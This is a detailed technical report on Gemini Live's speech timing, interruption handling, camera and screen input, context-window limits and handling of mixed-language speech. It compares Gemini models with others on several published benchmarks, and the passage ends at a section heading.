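In a turn-based design, a detector separate from the model controls when the assistant replies. It collects the user's speech until the turn seems to be over, then sends it to the model for an answer. To support interruptions, known as barge-in, the detector keeps running during the reply and cancels it when it finds speech. Developers can adjust or replace the detector without changing the model. But the model does not process what the user is saying during its own reply, so it cannot determine whether an "mm-hm"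 needs a reaction, and it cannot say "mm-hm" itself while the user tells a long story.

A full-duplex system listens and speaks at the same time. In its purest form, a single model receives the user's audio continuously, even while speaking, and decides many times a second whether to talk. Moshi, an open model from the French laboratory Kyutai, works this way.

Gemini Live is probably a mixture of a full-duplex and a turn-based system. Sound travels in both directions at once, and He and colleagues count it among the full-duplex systems. But Google says that a speech detector cancels the reply when the user interrupts, which is how a turn-based system handles interruptions.

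Researchers disagree about whether the model should decide when to speak. JD.com argues that constantly making this decision uses capacity the model needs for reasoning, so it gives the task to a separate layer. The company accepts that this makes replies slightly slower and loses some of the detail in the user's voice.

He and colleagues' results partly support this argument. The researchers played the same recorded speech to seven systems. Moshi and PersonaPlex, two open full-duplex models, were the best at giving short acknowledgements while the user talked, but they completed only 3 and 9 of 50 spoken tasks, such as solving a puzzle or counting down to an agreed word. A turn-based chain completed 38, but it spoke during every 1.5-second pause that the researchers had placed in the middle of sentences.

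On the other hand, among the six full-duplex systems alone, those with better timing also did better at the tasks (a rank correlation of 0.83). If timing took capacity away from reasoning, we would expect the opposite. But six systems is a very small sample, and the commercial ones are probably much larger than the open ones, which could explain why they did better at both.

The study also found that a slow connection can make an assistant seem more patient than it is. GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing tests when the researchers measured from the user's end, but 56% when they used the clock on OpenAI's server, which excludes about 1.5 seconds of delay. The model had begun to speak in 28 of the 30 pauses, but much of this speech reached the user only after the pause ended. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured a similar delay for GPT-Live, about 1.4 seconds. Gemini's server does not provide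 its own clock times, so nobody outside Google can make the same correction.

### How Gemini's models did in independent tests

Much of the evidence comes from Full-Duplex-Bench, a series of tests led by researchers at National Taiwan University. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), the first version covers pauses, backchannels, the ends of turns and interruptions, and mainly counts how often a model takes the turn. In the results listed in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash Live took the turn after 89.1% of interruptions but only 65.5% of the questions that users had finished normally. It also spoke during 25.5% of the pauses in one set of recordings and 31.0% in another.

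*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* is a harder test of interruptions than the first version. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) played 200 synthetic interruptions while the model was speaking and had another AI model judge whether it then dealt with what the user had said. Gemini 2.0 did so in 33% of cases and carried on with its old reply in 55%. It took 2.2 seconds on average to stop, against 0.23 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime. The 33% is compatible with the 89% in the first version because a model can take the turn after an interruption without answering it. The test program may also have contributed to the poor result if it did not clear its queued audio when Gemini's server reported an interruption. Lin and colleagues do not describe this step.

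A year later, JD.com ran the same test on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The table shows how often each model reacted correctly.

| What happens during the reply | Correct reaction | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts | Answer the user | 33% | 77% |
| The user says "uh-huh" or similar | Carry on | 93% | 95% |
| The user talks to someone else | Carry on | 99% | 66% |
| Other people talk in the background | Carry on | 30% | 66% |

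Gemini became far better at responding to real interruptions and at ignoring background voices. It became worse at ignoring remarks the user made to other people, perhaps because Google had made it more likely to stop for the user's voice. The comparison is inexact because two teams ran the tests, and JD.com was promoting its own system, which responded to 88% of interruptions. But JD.com had no obvious reason to overstate Gemini's performance, and small differences in procedure would not easily explain a rise from 33% to 77%.

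The change from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 looks less favourable. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the assistant interrupted the user, using 100 recordings of 12 real people, hesitations included, asking for things such as flight bookings. Gemini 2.5 interrupted in 14.1% of turns and Gemini 3.1 in 19.2%. Gemini 3.1 also failed to answer 22 of the 100 requests, compared with 8 for Gemini 2.5.

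*Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) points out that interruptions and answered requests should be considered together, because a system can avoid interrupting people by waiting, but may then miss its turn. Gemini 3.1 did worse than the older model on both measures. With 100 recordings, the rise in interruptions could be chance, but the drop in answered requests probably is not. Gemini 3.1 was faster, giving the useful part of its answer after 4.25 seconds instead of 7.26, and it completed slightly more tasks, 54% against 49%.

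Both models had trouble when users corrected themselves, such as by asking for a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston. Gemini 2.5 completed 47.1% of such requests and Gemini 3.1 only 35.3%. In 16.9% of cases, Gemini 3.1 called a tool before the user had finished speaking. This saves time if the request stays the same, but if the user switches to Boston, the assistant may already have searched for flights to New York.

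Interruptions also affect whether a voice assistant completes a longer task. *τ-Voice*, the study by Ray and colleagues that included the jigsaw puzzle call, tested voice agents from three companies on 278 tasks with simulated customers. Gemini 2.5 completed 45% of the shopping tasks when callers were clear and polite, but 33% when they interrupted, said "mm-hm", coughed and talked to other people. Background noise and foreign accents lowered its completion rate less.

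Ray and colleagues also scored the conversations themselves, under conditions that included noise and accents. Gemini spoke before the caller had finished in 21% of turns. The researchers call this the lowest rate, although their table gives 14% for OpenAI's model. Gemini correctly ignored 54% of the sounds that needed no reaction, compared with 6% for OpenAI's model. But OpenAI's model responded nearly every time it should have, while Gemini scored 69% on a measure that averages the share of turns it answered and the share of interruptions at which it stopped within two seconds.

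The most recent test is *InteractionBench*, for which He and colleagues recorded Gemini 3.1 Flash Live between 17 and 31 August 2026. Gemini stopped for all 29 interruptions and answered every one. Backchannels disrupted it in 17% of cases, compared with 50% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and 3% for GPT-Live. Gemini was much weaker at waiting, and spoke during 54% of the 1.5-second pauses. GPT-Realtime, with the same 500-millisecond silence setting, spoke during 13%.

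The silence setting may account for part of this weakness. Gemini usually began its reply about 1.1 seconds after the user's last word. With Google's default of roughly 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5, it would have begun after about 1.4 seconds, close to the end of the pause, and some replies would have come after the pause ended. Those replies would have overlapped the second half of the user's sentence, so the longer setting would have improved the score more than the conversation.

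The perfect score for interruptions also needs some caution. The interrupting requests came very early in the reply, and they were easy to recognise because they had nothing to do with it. The same model scored 77% in JD.com's test, where the interruptions were related to the conversation. Both tests used clean, synthetic voices, so the true rate for ordinary users could be lower than either figure. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 1,200 interruptions and found that they often failed to respond when interruptions were frequent or the surroundings were noisy.

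All the tests of Gemini used the Live API, not the Gemini app, and the recordings in *InteractionBench* ended two weeks before Gemini 3.8 Live came out. The test programs also sent recorded speech straight to the models, with no loudspeaker playing into a microphone, so the results don't include the echo-cancellation errors that a user with a phone on the table may well encounter.

After stopping at the right moment, a voice assistant also has to take account of what the user said. *EchoChain* (2026) criticises the earlier versions of Full-Duplex-Bench for measuring when a model yields without testing its reasoning afterwards. If a user calls out "no nuts, please" halfway through a recipe with almonds, for example, the assistant has to go back over the ingredients it has already read out, replace the almonds, and keep everything else the same.

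## How does it take in what the camera or screen shows?

The app sends Google's live models still pictures, at most one a second, rather than continuous video. It also sends sound from the microphone, and the model uses both to answer. The picture rate limits what Gemini Live can detect, and the size of each picture affects how long it can retain a scene. Most of the figures below are for the Live API, not the Gemini app.

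### From the camera to the model

A phone camera typically records about 30 frames a second. The app sends one frame a second as an ordinary image file, such as a JPEG, and discards the rest. Google recommends a size of 768 by 768 pixels.

The sound travels over the same connection in much smaller pieces. Google's *Live API best practices* recommends pieces of 20 to 40 milliseconds, so 25 to 50 of them pass between one picture and the next. The server turns pictures and sound into tokens and adds them to the context window, where the model can connect a spoken "this" with the object in view. But Google warns developers that this channel favours fast responses over an exact order. If a user swings the camera between two bottles while asking "Is this one stronger than this one?", the model could match the words to the wrong bottle.

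The model also receives pictures when nobody is talking. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, each turn includes all the video frames by default, whereas the previous model included only those from periods of activity. Google suggests that developers who want to save money send frames only when there is sound. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API* describes a compromise used by default in a popular toolkit for building voice agents, which takes one frame a second while the user speaks and one every three seconds otherwise.

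### How fast video fills the context window

Live sound uses 25 tokens a second and live video 258, according to Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*. At the combined rate of 283 tokens a second, a conversation with the camera on would reach the 131,072-token input limit of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in about 7.7 minutes. Sound alone would take 87 minutes, or 68 at Google's rate for recorded audio. The real times are shorter because the model's replies and any typed text use up the same space.

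The figure of 258 may be out of date for this model. Google's *Media resolution* gives 70 tokens per video frame as the default for the Gemini 3 family, and 280 at the high setting. The price list implies an even lower number. Google charges developers $1 per million tokens of video for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which it equates to $0.002 a minute. That works out to 2,000 tokens a minute, or about 33 a second.

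| Source of the video rate | Video tokens per second | Sound tokens per second | Minutes to reach 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session guide | 258 | 25 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 default, one frame a second | 70 | 25 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 high setting, one frame a second | 280 | 25 | 7.2 |
| Price of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | about 33 | 25 | about 38 |

*Gemini Live 2.5 token counting*, a post on Google's forum, reports a measurement of 258 tokens a second, but on an older model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 23 minutes is probably a better estimate than 7.7, since the 70-token rate applies to its own model family. The price fits the 70-token rate only if Google assumed about one frame every two seconds.

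Google limits sessions with video to two minutes unless the developer turns on compression. It attributes the limit to the size of the context window, but two minutes at 283 tokens a second would fill only about a quarter of it. The most likely explanation is that the limit was set for an earlier, smaller window. In June 2025, Google listed a context window of only 32,000 tokens, which video and sound would have filled in just under two minutes. Fifteen minutes of sound, the limit for sessions without video, would also have fit in that window, with some space left for the replies.

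### What happens when the window fills up

Google ends the session unless the developer turns on compression, which means the conversation can continue indefinitely. By default, compression starts when the context window is 80% full, at about 105,000 tokens, and reduces the contents to half that amount. The server discards or summarises the oldest turns but always keeps the developer's instructions. Google does not explain when the server discards turns and when it summarises them.

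At 283 tokens a second, the first compression would come after about six minutes and keep only the most recent three. The window would then refill over the next three minutes, so the model could use the last three to six minutes of video. At the lower rate of 70 tokens per frame, it could use the last 9 to 18 minutes.

A user might show Gemini the back of a cake-mix packet, throw it away, and ask seven minutes later how long to bake the cake. At the higher rate, the picture would be gone by then. Gemini could answer correctly only if a summary had preserved the baking time or someone had mentioned it since. Otherwise it should ask to see the packet again, but it might instead guess from general knowledge about cakes.

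Other systems are designed to keep more of what the camera showed. *Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA 2.0, a Huawei model that watches a video stream and talks about it. When pictures leave its window, a second model describes the important events as short questions and answers and puts them back into the context as text. This could preserve the baking time if the second model classed it as important.

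The connection has a separate limit of about ten minutes. The server warns the app roughly 60 seconds before the connection closes, and the app can then open a new one and continue the same session. According to Google's *Session management with Live API*, the app can resume up to two hours after the last session ended. If the developer has set this up properly, users should hardly notice the switch.

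A long visual memory is expensive for developers. The forum poster expected to pay for about 0.93 million video tokens an hour but was billed for about 9 million. Google's pricing probably explains the difference. Google charges for everything in the context window at every turn, so a developer pays for the same picture again each time the user speaks. This gives developers a reason to compress the context earlier than they have to.

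### What the model misses

At one picture a second, an event that lasts a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a picture. With LiveKit's default of one picture every three seconds during silence, the chance falls to about 7%. Google calls the Live API unsuitable for tasks that involve fast-changing video, such as commentary on high-speed sports. Slow movement is also a problem. A single picture of a half-open door does not show whether someone is opening or closing it, so the model has to compare several pictures.

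Small text can become unreadable when the app shrinks the picture. If the app scaled a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels to fit into a 768-pixel square, the result would be about 346 pixels wide, and letters that were 40 pixels high would be about 13. Legibility also depends on how many tokens are used for each frame. Google considers 70 tokens per frame enough for recognising most actions, but says that dense text and small details require the 280-token setting. Moving the camera closer to a label, or enlarging the text on a shared screen, should help at either setting.

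An answer can also describe a scene that has already changed. In the barge-in example above, the phone started playing the new answer 450 milliseconds after the server ended the user's turn. With the camera on, the model's newest picture at the end of the turn would have been between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds old when the answer started. If the answer lasted five seconds and the model used no newer pictures, its last words would describe a scene from about six seconds earlier. This delay hardly matters for a question about a houseplant, but it could be dangerous if a pedestrian asks whether the light is green.

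### Camera sharing, screen sharing and highlighting

Gemini Live has two ways of receiving pictures, which Google introduced in 2025, and one way of pointing at what they show.

| | Camera sharing | Screen sharing | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Sends the view from the front or rear camera | Sends everything on the phone's screen | Marks an object in the camera view |
| Typical use | Asking about a plant or a broken appliance | Getting help with another app | Finding the right tool in a toolbox |
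| Devices | Android and iOS | Android and iOS | Android; iOS promised but unconfirmed |

The entry for highlighting on iOS rests on 9to5Google's check in autumn 2025, and Google may have completed the rollout since.

On Android, the camera turns off when the user leaves the Gemini app, locks the phone or puts the conversation on hold. It turns back on automatically only after a hold. Screen sharing continues in other apps but stops when the user locks the phone or puts the conversation on hold, and the user then has to restart it. Google also offers Guided Vision, which gives spoken cues while the camera is on, meant to help with tasks such as reading a small label or understanding the surroundings.

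Highlighting an object requires more from the model than a spoken answer does, because the app needs the object's location. Google's announcements don't explain the method. AURA 2.0 produces four numbers that define a box around the object in a particular frame, and Gemini may do something similar. But the user's hand moves between pictures, so unless the app follows the object in the live view, a box calculated from a picture one second old could end up around a neighbouring object.

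### What users share without meaning to

Screen sharing sends the full screen, not just one app, so a message that pops up during a conversation about a spreadsheet could reach Google's servers in the next picture. According to Google, the mute button turns off the microphone, but the camera or screen continues to be shared. Somebody who mutes the assistant to talk privately may still be showing it the room. Putting the conversation on hold stops both the microphone and the sharing.

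When other companies build apps with the Live API, Google uses content from the free tier to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. If the developer allows sessions to resume, Google also stores the state of the conversation for two or 24 hours after the connection ends, depending on the service. This presumably includes recent pictures, since the resumed session keeps its context. The Gemini app has its own privacy notice, so its users can't rely on the developer terms.

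### Answering a question and speaking up unprompted

In their work on AURA 2.0, Li and colleagues distinguish three ways an assistant with a camera can respond to a scene. It can answer at once when a user asks, "Is the kettle boiling?" It can accept a standing request, such as "Tell me when the kettle boils", and respond when that happens. Or it can speak without being asked, for instance to point out that the user has left the tap running.

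The standing request is much harder to handle than the immediate question because the model has to keep deciding whether to speak. AURA 2.0 produces a marker for either silence or a response for every short piece of video. Silence was the correct choice in about 95 to 97% of the decisions in its training data. Li and colleagues had to adjust the training for this imbalance because a model could score well by never speaking. For unrequested remarks, the model also has to choose a subject and avoid repeating itself.

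Gemini's live models mainly answer when someone speaks to them. Google tells developers that the Live API expects user input before it responds. *EgoVoice* (2026), which tested the Gemini 2.5 live model on video filmed from the wearer's point of view, explains that voice activity detection triggers the replies. A silent event on camera, such as steam rising from a kettle, therefore does not trigger one.

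The proactive audio option only allows the model to stay silent, not to speak up, so it doesn't solve the problem. *EgoVoice* turned the option on and still described the model as responding primarily to speech. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live does not support the option.

The Live API accepts text during a conversation, so a developer could work around the problem by having the app send a hidden message every few seconds, such as "Has the kettle boiled? If not, say nothing." But each message might start a new turn, and Google would charge the developer for the whole context window each time. The model might also reply to each message that the kettle has not boiled, despite the instruction to say nothing.

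Li and colleagues, however, list Gemini Live among the systems that accept monitoring instructions from the user. Their list is in a survey of related work and cites material on the newer Gemini 3.8 Live, so the two accounts may describe different models. They know of no earlier model, including Gemini, trained to start open-ended conversations without being asked.

### How well Gemini understands video in tests

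The most direct comparisons between Gemini and people use an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. In StreamingBench, models answer questions at particular moments in a video, using only what has appeared so far. *What Should a Streaming Video Model Remember?* (2026) lists results in which people answered 91.5% correctly and Gemini, at one frame a second, answered 75.7%. Gemini came closest to people on questions about text in the video, with 84.7% against 92.5%. It was much worse at counting, with 48.7% against 91.3%, perhaps because a repeated action can fall between two frames.

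OVO-Bench separates questions about the present from questions about earlier parts of the video. *Em-Garde* (2026) lists these scores for the same Gemini model:

| OVO-Bench task | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the current scene, average | 93.2% | 70.8% |
| Reading text | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Spatial relations | 92.7% | 54.5% |
| Recalling earlier events, average | 92.3% | 62.3% |

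The text result suggests that one frame a second is often enough for reading if the letters are large and stay in view. The older model did poorly on spatial relations, which matter for a feature that points at objects. Later Gemini models are probably better at both, so these results are not a reliable measure of today's Gemini Live.

*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) tested a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on video tasks meant to be hard to solve from text alone. When picking what would happen next from four choices, Gemini was right 69.6% of the time and people 80%. On a yes-or-no test of memory for causes and effects, Gemini scored 58%, only slightly better than guessing, and people scored 80%. On a third task, finding frames by their place in time, Gemini scored 30% and people only 44%, while guessing would score 25%. Gemini's weakness with time and order would matter to a user who asks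 what they did just before the machine stopped. But these were not real-time tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is not a live model.

A good score on recorded video is little evidence that a model can respond at the right time. *OmniInteract* (2026) therefore played 250 videos with their original sound to models that had to respond as the stream arrived. It defined 1,430 moments when a response was due, and scored content and timing. The best model scored 0.368 out of 1. On requests that needed several responses, such as guiding a user through a task step by step, the best score was 0.052. It also found that models that were good at mathematics offline did not necessarily remain good at it in live interaction.

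Tests of standing requests differ in what they count as a timely alert. *OmniPro* (2026) uses instructions such as "Let me know when the kettle whistles" and gives priority to events that a model can detect only by listening, which makes the frame rate less important. *StreamArena* (2026) counts an alert as timely only if the model reacts to something that appeared between half a second before the event and two seconds after it. One frame a second is enough to meet this limit, but at one frame every three seconds, the next frame would come too late about a third of the time, even for a model that made no mistakes.

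StreamArena times an alert by the moment in the video that triggers it, not by when the user hears it, so an assistant could pass and still tell the user two seconds late that the milk is boiling over. Speaking at the right time is also not enough, because an assistant that comments on everything would catch every event. *Omni-Life* (2026), a set of everyday tasks arranged by type of user, situation and device, therefore specifies when the assistant should step in and when it should keep quiet.

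## How does it deal with several languages in one conversation?

Handling several languages can mean any of four tasks: holding a whole conversation in one of many languages, following a user who asks one question in Spanish and the next in English, following a user who changes language mid-sentence, or translating between two people who do not share a language. An assistant can do well at one and badly at another, so a claim of "better" language handling means little unless it specifies the task.

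Code-switching means changing languages within a conversation or a sentence. Many bilingual people do it all the time, especially at work, where they keep an English term such as "ticket" or "payroll" inside a sentence in their own language. Google promised to support it well before August. Google Cloud told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* that the older model could switch between languages without any setup. The upgrade Google planned to announce with Gemini 3.5 Live would therefore have improved support for code-switching rather than introduced it.

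### One sentence in two languages

Suppose a user says "Recuérdame mandar el invoice a Sarah before lunch" ("Remind me to send the invoice to Sarah before lunch"). Some chained assistants first identify one language and then transcribe everything in it. Such a system would probably choose Spanish here, because the sentence starts in Spanish, and match all the sounds to Spanish words. "Invoice" might become "envío" (shipment), and "before lunch" might be dropped because it doesn't sound like anything in Spanish. The language model would then receive a fluent request to send Sarah a shipment, with no sign of the error.

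Real systems make similar mistakes. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) quotes a Swahili speaker who uses the English phrase "plaster work" while describing building work. Omnilingual, a transcription model for more than 1,600 languages, left the phrase out in three places but otherwise produced a smooth Swahili text. Google's Gemini 3.6 kept the phrase. *CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that when nobody tells OpenAI's Whisper the language of a mixed recording, it detects one language and translates the rest into English.

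A native audio model can interpret a sentence without first settling on a language. It receives the sound as tokens and can use its training in both languages and the earlier conversation to identify a word. If the user had mentioned Sarah's invoice a minute before, "invoice" would be an easy guess. The model still has to write the word correctly when it calls the reminder app, so a mishearing can end up in the reminder.

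The design makes good results possible but does not guarantee them. *CS3-Bench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that take in and produce speech on 362 factual questions in Mandarin with English names or terms in them, and on the same questions in English. All seven did worse on the mixed version. The most accurate, Kimi-Audio, fell from 80.4% to 52.8%, and the least accurate, VocalNet-ML, fell from 77.1% to 26.2%. The study did not test Gemini.

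This comparison probably overstates the effect of mixing. The control questions were in English rather than pure Mandarin, so a model that is weaker in Mandarin would also have lost points. The researchers also picked questions that are hard to express in Mandarin alone. But mixing seems to account for part of the loss, because VocalNet-ML rose to 42.0% after training on mixed conversations and translated speech. Training it to transcribe the spoken English words before answering added only another 1.4 points.

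*VocalBench-zh* (2025) later used the same benchmark and reported accuracy losses of 34% to 75% for most models. In everyday conversation, most of them failed to understand 10% to 30% of the mixed-language requests.

### Choosing the language of the reply

A transcript can keep a sentence in two languages, but an assistant also has to choose a language for its reply. In the invoice request, four words are Spanish, three are English and "Sarah" could be either. If the user had added "please" and "today", the English words would have outnumbered the Spanish ones, although the grammar would still have been Spanish. Replying in the language that supplies the grammar is therefore safer than choosing one by counting words.

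A language switch between turns can be harder to interpret, because a user who moves from Spanish to English may want to continue in English or just be reading out an email's subject line.

In Google's Live API, native audio models choose the reply language themselves. Developers can't set a language code and can only influence the choice through written instructions. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, suggests telling the model to answer in whatever non-English language it hears, or always to answer in one particular language. Both sample instructions include the word "unmistakably", which suggests that the model sometimes replied in the wrong language, though Firebase gives no figures. A fixed language would suit a Spanish lesson, but the assistant would then no longer switch languages when the user does.

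The models in Liu and colleagues' study rarely chose the wrong main language. At least 95.9% of each model's answers to the factual questions were mainly in Mandarin. This was a fairly easy test, since the questions were mainly in Mandarin too. The models had more trouble saying the English words in their answers. Whisper, a speech recogniser, could identify only 54% to 82% of them. But Whisper has its own problems with mixed speech, so the models' pronunciation may have been better than these figures suggest.

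A model can also start in the right language and then switch to another. *OLA* (2026), which studied written replies to questions that mixed languages, describes models that changed language mid-sentence for no clear reason. After a question in Korean and English, some models inserted words in Chinese or in Cyrillic script. A reader can skip a stray word, but a listener who does not know the language may lose track of what is being said.

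The assistant could instead mix languages as the user does. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) tested this with a bilingual agent, based on GPT-4, that worked on a task with each participant. People performed best and were most satisfied when the agent switched languages in predictable ways. They did significantly worse when it switched in places bilingual speakers would find ungrammatical. An assistant that copied its user's mixing without knowing these patterns could be harder to understand than one that stayed with Spanish.

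### Word error rate

Most studies of mixed speech measure transcription and report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said. The table compares two possible transcripts of the eight-word invoice request.

| Transcript (illustrative) | Wrong | Missing | Added | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recuérdame mandar el envío a la Sarah | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
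| Remind me to send the invoice to Sarah before lunch | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |

An assistant could act correctly on the English translation, even though it has the higher error rate. With the Spanish transcript, the assistant would send the wrong thing and have no specific time to send it. The error rate can also exceed 100%, because added words count as errors. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Whisper reached 149% on Mandarin mixed with English.

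Gupta and colleagues therefore also used an answer error rate. One language model writes three questions about the original sentence, and a second answers them twice, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. The first model then compares the answers, and the error rate is the share of questions on which they differ. For the invoice request, the questions might be what to send, to whom and when. The second model would get two of the three wrong from the Spanish transcript and none wrong from the translation.

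### Gemini 3.5 Transcribe

Google's most detailed recent claims about speech that mixes languages concern Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which it released on 26 August. Android Authority reported that the model also came to Gemini Live. If so, it most likely improved the session transcripts, not the spoken replies.

Transcribe detects more than 85 languages automatically. According to Google's *Audio transcription*, it can follow changes of language between and within sentences without any setup. Google Cloud describes the detection as "utterance-based", which could mean the model assigns one language to each stretch of speech, but it also says the model can handle mixed languages during a session. Both guides advise developers to name the language if they know it. Developers can name more than one, and Google Cloud's sample code lists Italian and US English together. An app for the user in the example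 could list Spanish and English.

Google reports a word error rate of 4.0% for streaming audio (about one error in every 25 words) and 2.6% for recordings (about one in 38), as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Live transcription is harder because the model has to produce text before it hears the rest of the sentence. With a recording, it can use the words that come later. Transcribe partly makes up for this by sending provisional text, then a final version.

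Google also reports error rates on FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark, of 5.50% for streaming and 5.04% for recordings across a selection of what it calls top languages. Google does not say that either test included mixed speech, and it has not published a separate figure for code-switching. The low rates are good evidence of accurate transcription in major languages, but the system could still often get a single English word in a Spanish sentence wrong.

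### Gemini 3.5 Live Translate and the new option in Gemini Live

Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which Google released on 9 June, handles translation between two speakers. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a model that detects more than 70 languages and keeps the speaker's intonation, pace and pitch. It translates while the speaker is still talking, staying a few seconds behind. The delay is a compromise between falling further behind and having to guess words that haven't been spoken yet, such as the main verb in a German sentence, which may come last.

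The model differs from both Transcribe and the dialogue model that Google adopted for Gemini Live in March:

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces | Spoken replies | Text | Translated speech and a transcript |
| Languages, according to Google | More than 90 | More than 85 | More than 70 |
| Starts | When the user's turn ends | During speech or from a recording | While the speaker is still talking |
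| Can call outside tools | Yes | In the Gemini app for Macs | No |

With Live Translate, the developer sets a target language, so the model does not have to choose which language to reply in. Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API* explains that if speech is already in the target language, the model either stays silent or repeats it, depending on a setting. An app could translate both ways between a Hindi speaker and an English speaker by running two sessions, one for each target language, and setting each to stay silent when it hears its own target language.

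Google DeepMind says the model has difficulty detecting languages when speakers have non-native accents, switch languages rapidly or use similar languages (Google's example is Spanish and Portuguese). Google tells developers that these errors should affect only the transcript of the speaker's words and that the translation should still be accurate.

In contrast, *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview intermittently outputs English instead of configured target language*, a developer's post on Google's forum, reports that about half of the English sentences came back in English when the target was Spanish. For example, "I want to go to the cinema" came back as "I want to go to the". The transcript also sometimes labelled English speech as German. This is a single report, and the developer's own app may have contributed, but when a sentence comes back in English, the translation has failed, not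 just the transcript.

Google first offered Live Translate to developers and in the Google Translate app, and ran a limited test in Google Meet, its video-meeting service. In Meet, it replaced a system that handled five languages and translated only to and from English. Google says the new version covers more than 2,000 language combinations, which is consistent with the 2,415 pairs that 70 languages form.

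Translation then appeared in Gemini Live itself. In *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier*, published by Android Authority on 1 September, Keverenge (2026) reported that some Android users had a new "Turn on live translation" option below the list of voices in the settings. When the site set it to detect Hindi and translate into English, translated captions appeared during the conversation. Some phones had the redesigned screen without the translation option, so Google was evidently releasing the two parts gradually.

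The test shows that the option worked for at least one pair of languages. Keverenge gives no error rate or delay, and does not describe translating from English back into Hindi or trying sentences that mix the two, which are common in India. Keverenge also does not name the model behind the option. Live Translate is the obvious candidate because Google had already built it for this purpose, but a dialogue model can also translate when asked. Either way, the option is not evidence that Gemini 3.5 Live had launched.

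### How Gemini models did on mixed speech

Two studies from 2026 tested Gemini on speech that mixes languages, with very different results. Gupta and colleagues, mostly from the business software company ServiceNow, used 1,212 sentences of the kind employees say to a helpdesk. A language model mixed English into sentences in another language, synthetic voices read them aloud, and native speakers checked the results. Ashungafac and colleagues collected 61 hours of real speech in 16 African languages and language varieties from YouTube videos and podcasts. So far they have tested five systems on 12 of the 16.

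| Speech mixed with English | Gemini model | Voices | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3 Flash | Synthetic | 2.8% |
| French | 3 Flash | Synthetic | 4.0% |
| German | 3 Flash | Synthetic | 4.6% |
| Canadian French | 3 Flash | Synthetic | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 3 Flash | Synthetic | 9.0% |
| Swahili | 3.6 | Real | 36.4% |
| Amharic | 3.6 | Real | 45.1% |
| Yoruba | 3.6 | Real | 77.3% |
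| Luganda | 3.6 | Real | 96.0% |

Over all 12 African languages, Gemini 3.6 averaged 55.1%. The gap between the two studies may come partly from the noise, hesitation and overlapping voices in real recordings. The models have also probably had far less training material in Luganda than in Spanish. Neither study separates these effects. Together they show that a low error rate on clean Spanish is a poor guide to the error rate on a Yoruba podcast, but neither tested one of Gemini's live dialogue models.

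Some of the errors are in spelling, so a voice assistant could understand the words and still produce a transcript that scores badly. Gemini 3 Flash wrote Mandarin in traditional characters, while the correct transcripts used simplified ones. Its error rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0% when the researchers converted the characters. In Amharic, Gemini 3.6 wrote "Yale University" in Ethiopic script, which counted as an error although it may have heard the name correctly. Yoruba transcripts also need accent marks, because "igba" can mean "time", "calabash" or "two hundred" depending on tone.

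Gemini was one of the four strongest systems in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Its answer error rates ranged from 2.3% for German to 5.9% for Mandarin, and did not differ significantly from those of the other three. ElevenLabs' Scribe, also in that group, had the lowest word error rate on all four European language pairs, but ElevenLabs also made the synthetic voices used in the tests, which may have helped Scribe.

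The researchers compared each mixed-language sentence with versions entirely in English and entirely in the other language to see how much of the difficulty came from mixing. For Gemini and the other two systems with the fewest word errors, mixing raised the word error rate by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. Part of this increase may have occurred because the researchers told the systems the language of the single-language versions but not of the mixed ones.

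Most of the added errors did not change the meaning. The serious ones often involved codes and addresses. Every system transcribed the computer name "host-2854" correctly in English and in French but got it wrong in the mixed sentence, where one wrote "host2win54". When mixing languages damaged such a detail, the answers to the questions got worse about 40% of the time, compared with about 5% otherwise.

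Hugging Face's *Can Voice Agents Handle Bilingual Customers?* (2026), an earlier account of the same project, found that errors clustered on the English words, even though these systems usually handle English best. The reason may be that speakers switch to English for technical terms and names, which are difficult in any language. When speakers mixed French and English, each additional switch made an error more likely for six of the seven systems.

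Ashungafac and colleagues' results call for more caution because the researchers work for Intron, whose own system, Sahara V2.5, had the lowest average error rate at 35.9%. They also told every system the main language of each recording, which real users rarely do, so Gemini could do worse without that help. But Gemini came within 2.3 percentage points of Sahara in Swahili, so Intron's interest in the result does not fully explain the findings. Even Sahara got about a third of the Swahili words wrong.

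Systems with the same overall error rate can also differ in how well they handle a change of language. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared 11 systems, not including Gemini, on mixed English and Yoruba. Two had the same overall rate, 66.2%, but one did better on all three measures of accuracy around a change of language. Every system had a higher error rate on the word where the language changed than across the few words around it. For Parakeet, a transcription model from Nvidia, the rates were 68.9% and 65.2%.

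### Why the number of languages says little about quality

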